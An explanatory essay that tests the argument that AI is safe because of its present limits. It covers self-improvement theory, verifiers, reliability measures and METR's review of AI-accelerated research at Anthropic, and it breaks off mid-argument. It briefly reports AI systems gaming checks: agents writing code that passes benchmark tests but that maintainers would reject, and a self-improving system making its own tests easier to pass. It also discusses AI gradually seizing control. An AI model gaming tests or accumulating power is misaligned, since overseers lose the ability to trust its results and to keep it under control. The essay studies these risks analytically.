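# Whether the Present Limits of AI Systems Make Them Safe

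## What does the argument from present limits claim?

The argument from present limits is that AI systems are safe because they lack an ability that serious harm would require. People make this argument in response to warnings that advanced AI will be used to build weapons or attack computer networks on a large scale, or that AI systems will permanently escape human control. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Companies now run these models as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model works toward it over many steps, using a web browser, a command line or other software. People who doubt the warnings often argue that these agents still cannot build better versions of themselves without human help, or that they fail too often on long and difficult jobs to carry out a harmful one.

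Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A catastrophe caused by AI requires some ability X.
2. Present AI systems lack X.
3. They will go on lacking X for the period in question.
4. So AI will cause no such catastrophe in that period.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. In public debate, though, people often state only premise 2 and leave listeners to fill in the rest, which is easy to do wrongly. X has to mean the same thing in every line, and the conclusion covers only the catastrophes named in premise 1 and the period named in premise 3.

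Nobody is certain of the premises, either, and the doubts add up. Suppose someone gives each premise a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false could then be as high as 15%, so the argument alone cannot establish that the risk of catastrophe is lower than that. The true risk may be far lower, but we would need other reasons to think so. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction-level harm. Even with 95% confidence in each premise, the argument could not rule out a risk of that size. Bengio generally replies to "no worry" arguments that, with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

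Companies and outside reviewers also use a stricter version, called the inability argument, in formal safety assessments. They argue that a system could not cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it.

### Self-improvement as the missing ability

X is usually one of two abilities. The first is self-improvement. The idea that it matters goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

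Good was hopeful about this. He opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. That failed prediction is a fair reason to distrust forecasts of this kind, but Good's claim that an explosion follows if such a machine exists does not depend on the date.

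The threshold may also be lower than the one Good set. Bengio argues that a system need only match the best humans at AI research, because a developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once, without breaks, and so multiply the research workforce.

Whether present systems have this ability depends on which of two things is meant. In AI-assisted development, AI speeds up the building of better AI while people still direct the work. In autonomous self-improvement, AI designs and builds better successors without people doing or directing the work. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, drew much the same distinction in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), where he called the two "weak" and "strong" recursion. Most technologies show weak recursion. Iron Age smiths, for example, used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried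 the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology to plan and carry out the development of its own successor, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Ball sees ample evidence that AI companies are now using AI in the weak way, on a large and quickly growing scale, and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

The most detailed outside review of research at an AI company fits that reading, with some caveats. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and reviews companies' claims about their risks, spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, but it saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.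 Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Premise 2 looks much easier to defend if X is autonomous self-improvement than if X is AI-assisted development, which is plainly under way. But defining X as autonomous self-improvement also weakens premise 1. Ball himself thinks that weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than anyone has yet seen, and could significantly raise the risk from the top systems in fields such as cryptography, biomedicine and chemical design. If he is right, a catastrophe could come before autonomous self-improvement, so showing that AI cannot yet build its own successor is not enough to support the argument.

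Recursive self-improvement means a loop in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. News reports often use the term for any autonomous self-improvement. But a system might build its successor with no human help and gain a little less in every round, which would be autonomous self-improvement but not Good's explosion.

### Reliability as the missing ability

The other usual choice for X is the reliable completion of long harmful tasks. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under favourable conditions, while reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated runs and changed conditions. A home cook whose soufflé rises two times out of ten is capable of making one, but not reliably enough to work in a restaurant, and she might do even worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

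*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further with four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when run again under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a tool that times out. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, is whether its failures do only limited damage. The paper treats all four as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be highly reliable within its range.

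Their measure of consistent outcomes shows how the word "inconsistent" can mislead. An evaluator runs an agent on the same task several times, takes the share of successes p, and computes (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible value, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds and one that never succeeds both score 1. Calling an agent inconsistent therefore does not imply that it usually fails. The argument from present limits needs the separate claim that agents succeed at long harmful tasks too rarely to cause a catastrophe.

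Even that leaves out accidents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If so, an agent could cause serious harm while failing at an innocent task, even if it lacked the skill to complete a harmful one.

The claim about self-improvement and the claim about reliability could each be true without the other. A model that could never improve itself might still complete a long break-in for a criminal group. Even a model too erratic to finish that break-in might help researchers a great deal in building its successor, because they can run a hundred experiments and keep only the one result that checks out. The evidence about self-improvement comes mostly from inside AI companies, while the evidence about reliability comes from repeated test runs, which outsiders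 can often do themselves. If AI does come to improve AI, however, reliability is among the things likely to improve, so anyone whose argument depends on agents staying unreliable for many years also needs a view about self-improvement.

### Where the objections bear

Two objections count against premise 1, that a catastrophe requires the ability. Humans are unreliable too, and some of them have caused enormous harm, so high reliability can hardly be necessary for it. And where a single success is enough, a system that usually fails may do the damage anyway if someone runs it often enough. (Bengio's own remark about human weakness is a little different. He notes that many people also reason badly, "hallucinate" answers and act inconsistently, and infers that AI may be closer to human level than some suppose.)

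Weak testing counts against premise 2, that present systems lack the ability. Testers may miss an ability because they used too few trials, the wrong tasks or too little effort. In its February 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model could not do such research in key fields.

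In the same review, METR criticized premise 1. It wrote that the argument in Anthropic's safety case missed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully, and that this could also contribute to the danger. This is again the gap between assisted development and autonomous self-improvement.

The main objection to premise 3, that the lack will last, is that developers are trying to end it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, for example, has said it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028. Bengio calls it misleading to talk as though AI capabilities will stay at their current level. A sceptic can rightly answer that trying does not guarantee success, but the case then needs a reason why the work will fail or take a long time, and the present lack of the ability does not provide one.

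### Three conclusions that people run together

"No danger now" is the most modest conclusion. It covers particular systems at a particular date, so it relies very little on premise 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. METR also called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which is compatible with the risk being low.

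"No sudden takeoff" is the claim that AI will not go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. Most recent sceptical writing on self-improvement argues for this or something close to it. Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no such explosion is imminent. Grace (2022) observes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that feedback loops run at very different rates and that technology already helps to improve technology, so finding a loop does not show that an explosion is coming.

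Slow progress may still be dangerous. In Grace's account of the standard case for existential risk, superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or it might gradually gain control by accumulating power and resources. Doubts about a sudden takeoff apply only to the rapid route. The economics writer Noah Smith notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems too hard for human mathematicians in about three years, and people do not count that as an explosion. He sees no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than the kind of progress already happening.

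Few of these sceptics make the much larger claim that AI poses no danger at all. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Ball wants outside evaluators embedded in the largest AI companies and audits of their safety practices. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential but still foresees "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that gains on automatically checkable tasks add up to self-improvement, which is a claim about AI's limits rather than its safety.

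The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, comes closer to the larger claim. He writes that fears of all-powerful models spiralling out of human control have no basis in reality, though he grants that recursive self-improvement is "concerning" on the face of it. To conclude from present limits that there is no danger at all, one would have to show that every route to catastrophe, including misuse, accident and gradual loss of control, requires the missing ability, and that AI systems will never acquire it.

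## Why might AI systems be unable to improve themselves?

The argument from present limits requires a reason to think AI systems will remain unable to improve themselves, and in 2026 several writers offered one. Some describe a barrier in principle, such as a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from itself. Others expect AI systems to improve themselves, but slowly and wastefully.

A proven barrier to self-improvement would be valuable, but it would block only one route to catastrophe. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) thinks his arguments should lower estimates of existential risk. He still warns that AI systems that never improve themselves could hack, deceive people or help someone carry out a biological attack, and that the harm could be on the scale of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

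### Learning from one's own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, studies a simple closed loop. A language model writes a large body of text, a successor trains on that text and writes the text for the next model, and so on, with nothing entering from outside. Zenil argues that nothing in such a loop makes the models better.

Part of the argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. A detective who has only a witness statement and a case file can reread, summarise and cross-reference them, but nothing she writes can hold more information about who did it than they already held. In symbols, I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B), where M is the unknown fact, D is the data, B is background knowledge, Y is whatever someone works out from D and B, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The same limit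 applies to a model in a closed loop, with no new data from outside, so no number of rounds will add information about the world.

This limit is looser than it sounds, because having information is different from being able to use it. The product of two huge prime numbers determines the primes, yet finding them can take an enormous amount of computing. Zenil gives the simpler example of a list of eight entries, seven of them 0 and one of them 1, which contains three bits of information about where the 1 is. Someone with time to read only four entries gets two bits on average, and someone who reads all eight gets three. More computation on the same data can therefore make a system more capable without violating the theorem, much as a mathematician locked in a room with a set of axioms could go on proving new results for years.

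Zenil's point about the training objective is harder to answer. Standard training penalises a model for every difference between its own probabilities and those of the text it learns from. If the present model Q wrote all of that text, the expected penalty for a successor R is H(Q) + D(Q‖R). H(Q), the entropy of Q, does not depend on R, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when the two are identical. Perfect training would therefore make R a copy of Q, and any improvement has to come from something else.

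Imperfect training on a model's own output can produce a model that is worse than a copy. Each round uses a finite sample, so rare things drop out by chance and do not come back. In Zenil's simplest model, each round of N samples removes an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity, defined as the chance that two random draws differ. With 100 samples a round, about 37% of the original diversity would be left after 100 rounds. Researchers have seen a similar decline, called model collapse, in real models trained repeatedly on generated text.

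The January 2026 version of the paper went further than this, and the current version gives up several of its claims:

- The January version held that collapse is inevitable once the share of outside signal in training shrinks toward zero. The current one shows why that does not follow. If the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the share heads for zero but so does the model's remaining error. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error stays for good. The outcome depends on the total outside influence over all rounds.
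- Zenil now calls it "too strong" to claim that diversity falls by some fixed amount every round, whatever state the model is in. A model that has already lost nearly all its diversity has almost none left to lose.
- The January version treated increasingly autonomous systems as cut off from outside signal, so that collapse would follow from autonomy itself. The current version allows that a highly autonomous system could keep seeking outside evidence, for example by designing better experiments.

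The change on autonomy matters most for safety. The mathematics applies only to systems that never observe the world, but a system can improve itself without people while still observing it.

The main reply to the argument as a whole is that AI companies do not train models only on the models' own output. They also use verifiers, which check a proposed answer or change. A verifier can be a test, a proof checker, an experiment or a person. Zenil accepts that a program can learn chess or Go almost entirely from games against itself, because the rules and the winning condition stay fixed however the program changes. Similarly, a model that writes faster code can time the code on a trusted benchmark, and a model that writes proofs can submit them to a proof checker.

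Zenil also ran a small experiment in which programs had to predict a string of 0s and 1s generated by a hidden rule. Each program started with eight true digits and accepted one more digit in each of 14 rounds. Programs that accepted their own guesses ended at 54% accuracy on later digits, hardly better than chance, while those that received a true digit each round reached 99%. Both kinds of program agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement was useless as a sign of progress. But the verifier in this experiment supplied correct answers, and most real verifiers only accept or reject what a system proposes, which gives the system much less to learn from.

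### When models check their own reasoning

Around 2023, researchers hoped that a language model could improve an answer by criticising and then revising it. But Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revising could make answers worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as an influential negative result and traces what happened next.

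Developers mostly stopped asking models to judge themselves. Almost every newer system in the survey tests its revisions against something external, such as by running the code, retrieving a document or passing a plan to a program that checks its logic. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable. Unaided revision still helps somewhat when the model can check an explicit constraint, such as a word limit, but it helps less with substance. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than faithfulness to the original.

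Chen and colleagues then rank verifiers from formal proof checkers down to a model's own opinion of its work, and observe that self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is strongest. This is their reading of a very young literature (74% of the papers date from 2026), not a controlled comparison. Developers also put much effort into code and mathematics, where checking is easy, and that effort may explain some of the pattern. Still, the pattern fits both Zenil's argument and the result from 2023.

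The finding that models fail to correct their own reasoning is a poor reason to expect that AI cannot improve AI. Those models worked without help, and developers responded by providing it.

### Why the verifier matters more than the proposals

Suppose a very unreliable system keeps proposing changes to itself. In this invented example, 5% of its proposals would do one unit of good and 95% would do one unit of harm. If it adopted every proposal, it would lose an average of 0.90 units per proposal.

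Now suppose the system has a verifier that accepts 90% of the good changes and 2% of the bad ones. The accepted good changes add 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 units per proposal, and the accepted bad ones subtract 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. The net gain is 0.026, or one unit for about every 38 proposals. If the verifier accepts 10% of the bad changes instead, they subtract 0.095 and the system gets steadily worse.

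| Share of proposals that are good | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Net change per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% (no verifier) | 100% (no verifier) | −0.900 |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | +0.026 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | −0.050 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.000 |
| 2% | 90% | 2% | −0.002 |

With the lax verifier, raising the share of good proposals from 5% to 10% only stops the system from getting worse. Tightening the verifier makes the system improve, even without better proposals. An AI system can therefore improve itself when 19 out of 20 of its proposals are bad, provided that proposals are easy to generate and the verifier is good.

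The table also gives the sceptic some support. As a system improves, good changes presumably become harder to find, and once only 2% of proposals help, the loop no longer produces a net gain, even with the strict verifier. If each bad change did three units of harm, the strict verifier would let through 0.057 units of harm against 0.045 of benefit, and the system would get worse from the start.

The example also assumes that the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the proposer's, which may be false when one model checks another. Zenil reports measurements on 26 language models in which models from the same family departed from a set of simple reference predictors in more similar ways (a correlation of 0.47) than models from different families did (0.29). Zenil chose that test after an earlier one showed no family effect, and calls the finding exploratory. If it holds up, a model may tend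 to miss the mistakes made by a model from its own family.

### A loop that works, up to a point

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does improve its own performance. They built it at Alibaba and tested it on 250 legal research tasks, using 9,288 documents from an invented law firm. A typical task is to find the latest signed merger agreement that contains a certain kind of clause.

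The same model does the tasks and improves the system. It first explores the files and writes notes on where things are. It then attempts training tasks, studies its failures and edits a store of written instructions, skills and memories. After each edit, it retries the tasks it failed and a sample of those it passed, and keeps the edit only if it fixes failures without breaking anything. Copies of the model do this in parallel on different groups of tasks and then merge what they have learned.

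A task counted as passed only if the answer met every item on its marking list. On 100 tasks not used in the learning, the pass rate rose from 30% to 55% with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. Most answers had already been nearly right. With DeepSeek's model, the average share of items met rose only from 80% to 84%, so much of the gain came from completing answers that had fallen just short.

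These are real gains on unseen tasks, but they are a long way from Good's intelligence explosion. The model's weights did not change, nor did its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and retries. Recursa improved roughly as an employee does by keeping good notes. It also had a lot of outside help. The benchmark supplied the tasks and marking lists, a separate model graded every answer, and Zhu and colleagues had to revise 46 marking items that conflicted with the task or the documents.

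The gains also did not build on each other. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. Over the five rounds of the main run, the pass rate on the unseen tasks was 48%, 55%, 43%, 52% and 48% with DeepSeek's model, and 46%, 43%, 46%, 39% and 40% with Qwen's. With only 100 tasks, swings of several points could be chance. The reported 55% is the best of the five DeepSeek results. The version that did best on the training tasks came from round five and scored 48% on the unseen ones, still well above the starting 30%.

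This is weak evidence about loops in general. Five rounds of note-taking with a fixed model could level off because the notes had already captured most of what they can. Zhu and colleagues say they are now working on extending the method to the model and the scaffold.

### Does a system need to understand itself?

Another proposed barrier concerns self-knowledge. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines generally make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms produce offspring as complex as they are and, over generations, more complex ones. He concluded that there must be a critical level of complexity, below which each machine builds something simpler than itself and above which the process can become "explosive". He thought a machine above this level would need both a working mechanism and a description of that mechanism to build from.

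Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, suggest that something similar governs self-improvement. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To redesign itself completely, a system must be able to obtain and change an adequate description of its own relevant parts.
2. To choose its changes well, it must also be able to simulate how it operates. They call this ability introspection.
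3. Present language models show only partial versions of this, such as some ability to monitor their own performance. No evidence shows that they have full access to their own workings.
4. So present models are probably below the threshold, where improvement may stay partial, depend on outside support or decay.

The mathematics behind this is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own code and compute with it. Since this means introspective programs are possible, the theorem can hardly show that language models will never become introspective. Zhang and colleagues call introspection a "candidate" necessary condition, and they present the claim that current models fall short of it as a judgement about architecture that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They also have no way to measure how far below the threshold a given model is, which makes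 the hypothesis hard to test.

They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. This rules out a guarantee in every case, but not trial and error. Human engineers have no such procedure either, and they make progress by testing.

Even if an AI system could not completely redesign itself, it is doubtful that this would rule out lasting improvement. People built language models without an accurate account of how their own brains work, and those brains came from evolution, a process that involves no understanding. An AI system that designs a different AI system needs to know a lot about machine learning, but it may not need to know much about itself. If it does need that knowledge, its developers could give it the training code, experiment logs and weights to study with tools, as a human engineer would.

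Some self-modification already happens below the proposed threshold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, rewrites the code of its own scaffold and keeps an archive of versions. It is named after the Gödel machine, an earlier theoretical design that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it relies on test scores instead of proof. Zhang and colleagues stress that it still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people designed, which fairly limits how autonomous it can be called. But these are limits on how it verifies its changes, and better introspection would not obviously remove them.

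### Which "self" improves?

Much of this disagreement is about what the word "self" covers. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, notes that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed recursive self-improvement in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. People now often use the term for AI that automates AI research. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* similarly distinguishes a "hard" version, in which a system rebuilds its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals, from an "easy" one, in which AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI.

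The introspection argument is strongest against the hard version of self-improvement, in which a model operates on its own "brain". Even if no model can do this, an intelligence explosion could come just as well from a line of ever more capable successors, which is the more practical route.

Salvaggio argues that each improvement loop depends on an automatic signal that stands in for human judgement, and that a system is only as good as the signals people have installed for particular tasks. A model may have an excellent signal for whether code runs but no comparable one for whether a research idea is worth pursuing. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise. He also argues that running many agents at once may not help much, because they are copies with the same training and tend to converge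 on the same ideas.

Salvaggio's main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026. The study gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the human researchers then graded the agents' attempts. By his account, the agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the research, and kept pursuing approaches that were clearly not working.

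That is a serious weakness in present agents, but the microphone comparison does not explain it well. The agents could get information from outside by designing and running experiments, but they lacked the judgement to use it. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty in setting research directions to verification, and part to the earlier step of choosing what is worth testing. Better verifiers would help only with verification. Until AI systems can choose what to test, people can do it for them, which would be AI-assisted development and could still be fast.

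The verifier raises a harder problem. If it is separate from the part of the system being improved and never changes, the system can improve only at what the verifier measures. A chess program, for example, could learn to play perfectly and still be unable to do anything else. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues survey is limited in this way. An intelligence explosion is supposed to spread across every field, which Zenil argues would require the system to improve its methods of evaluation too. But a system that can change its own tests could seem to improve by making them easier to pass.

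This is the hardest theoretical objection to dismiss, but it does not prove that self-improvement is impossible, since human science has the same problem. Scientists keep revising their instruments, standards and theories, and this works because they do not revise everything at once and the next experiment can still prove them wrong. Zenil accepts that a self-improving system could do the same, but expects that keeping its tests reliable may become harder than thinking of changes.

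### Friction and diminishing returns

Lambert's argument doesn't depend on any of these barriers. He expects models to become central to their own development, and doubts only that the process will run away. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep producing better models, that each generation yields bigger gains than the last, and that no friction builds up. He instead expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", because adding computing power and agents also adds waste and repetition.

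How much this matters depends on how each round's gain compares with the last. If every round brings 80% of the previous gain, the total can never exceed five times the first gain. If every round brings the same gain, progress is linear, which is roughly what Lambert forecasts. An explosion requires gains that grow or rounds that keep getting shorter.

The friction Lambert explains in most detail is that the research AI can automate tends to be narrow. Agents are already useful for lowering a model's test loss, a single number that measures its prediction errors, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has released a tool that lets them do this on their own. But people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. Lambert says the best human researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is a different skill from lowering one number. He estimates that over 90% of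 the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1–3% of performance, especially from doing so without damaging the model's other abilities.

This is a practitioner's judgement and deserves some weight, but it describes what agents were good at in early 2026 and gives no reason why they could not learn to handle several goals at once. Lambert's historical evidence is weaker. He cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The passage he quotes supports this with a study that found patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since. But patents are a crude measure of discovery, and a fall in patents per person does not show that technology as a whole slowed down. If research gets harder while AI multiplies the number of researchers,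 progress could speed up or slow down, and economists model self-improvement as a race between these two effects.

Lambert's forecast, unlike a claim of impossibility, can be checked against the pace of progress inside AI companies. METR's review of Anthropic has already estimated a substantial acceleration there. A single jump to a faster pace would fit his view, but he would be wrong if the pace kept rising with each generation of models.

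## How much does AI now speed up the building of AI?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI. The estimate comes from METR's eleven-week review of the company, published on 5 November 2026. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The estimate covers only "well-specified" tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a way to check success.

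METR's researchers had not expected such a large acceleration, because they thought research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### What doubled

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which includes its unreleased models. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company made as much progress on benchmarks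 in one year as in the two years before, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7 in Claude Haiku 5.5's system card, the document in which the company describes the model's abilities and risks. METR said its own figure is higher because it added newer models that the public cannot use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October.

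thezvi makes a further claim about them. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise carried on at its old pace, but the blog holds that the internal models rule this out. That may be right, but a few extra models from one company are a thin basis for telling a single jump from a rate that is still rising. The interval around 1.9 also easily includes 1.7, so the difference between the two figures could be noise.

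The index might overstate real progress, partly because it mostly measures tasks that are easy to check, and a model can get better at passing checks without becoming equally useful. METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, includes an example from March 2026. AI agents wrote code that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

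Progress can also speed up on some tests and not on others. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry with four different measures. Three showed it, starting around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth, based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. (Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a real change.)

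METR's baseline could also make its figure too high. If Anthropic improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which METR considers possible, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But METR also gives reasons why its figure might be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated the practical effect of a new model.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

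METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from faster growth in its training compute, the computing power used to train models. Extra training compute is the usual explanation for better models. Infobae reports that METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, the central figure, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress by about 70%.

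The guess applies to October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution grew later. Epoch's finding about reasoning models suggests that a new training method can speed up progress across an industry even if AI systems are doing little of the research. So the acceleration alone does not show that AI caused it.

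The staff polls are the most striking evidence but probably the weakest. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR called the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had already said that its own past research showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

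Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. But people write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code may be less valuable. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. This is a lower bound and excludes any help with tasks other than coding.

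Between them, sceptics have complained that the public report lacks empirical rigour and that Anthropic's gains seem to come instead from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the gains. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball mentions two of these sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were both speaking for themselves.

Ball adds that inference compute, the computing power needed to run a finished model, matters as well as training compute. All the leading developers have increased their inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Anthropic's AI agents need this compute to write software, design experiments and analyse results.

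Ball's point about cost is fair, but it does not show that something other than AI caused the acceleration. A company pays for AI labour by buying inference compute, much as it pays for human labour with wages. If Anthropic's research sped up because it spent far more on running AI agents, then AI did speed up the research. Ball's point matters more for the future, because a company cannot keep multiplying its spending indefinitely.

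### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of what might slow progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and has not seen the full version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing.

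Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too, which would make the risks worse. He wrote that Anthropic plans to release its own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy.

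The second reason is a real one, but METR itself wrote that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and members of METR's team disagreed with one another. The full report may well make a stronger case than the public one, as thezvi believes, but it would not settle the question.

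METR's credibility depends partly on its independence. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a second report released the same day, METR criticised its host, Anthropic, writing that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

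Anthropic's interests are mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But saying so also has consequences under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risk as its models improve. One threshold in that policy is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic counts it as met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

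In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold in its policy. She may be right, but METR and the policy use slightly different baselines. METR compared the present rate of progress with the average over a period that may have been unusually slow, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, it could double METR's baseline and still fall short of its own threshold.

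### Why doubled progress may mean ten times the labour

Cotra argues that a doubling is consistent with the staff's claim of a twelvefold gain, because AI has to speed up researchers by much more than two times to double overall progress. Her estimate has three steps.

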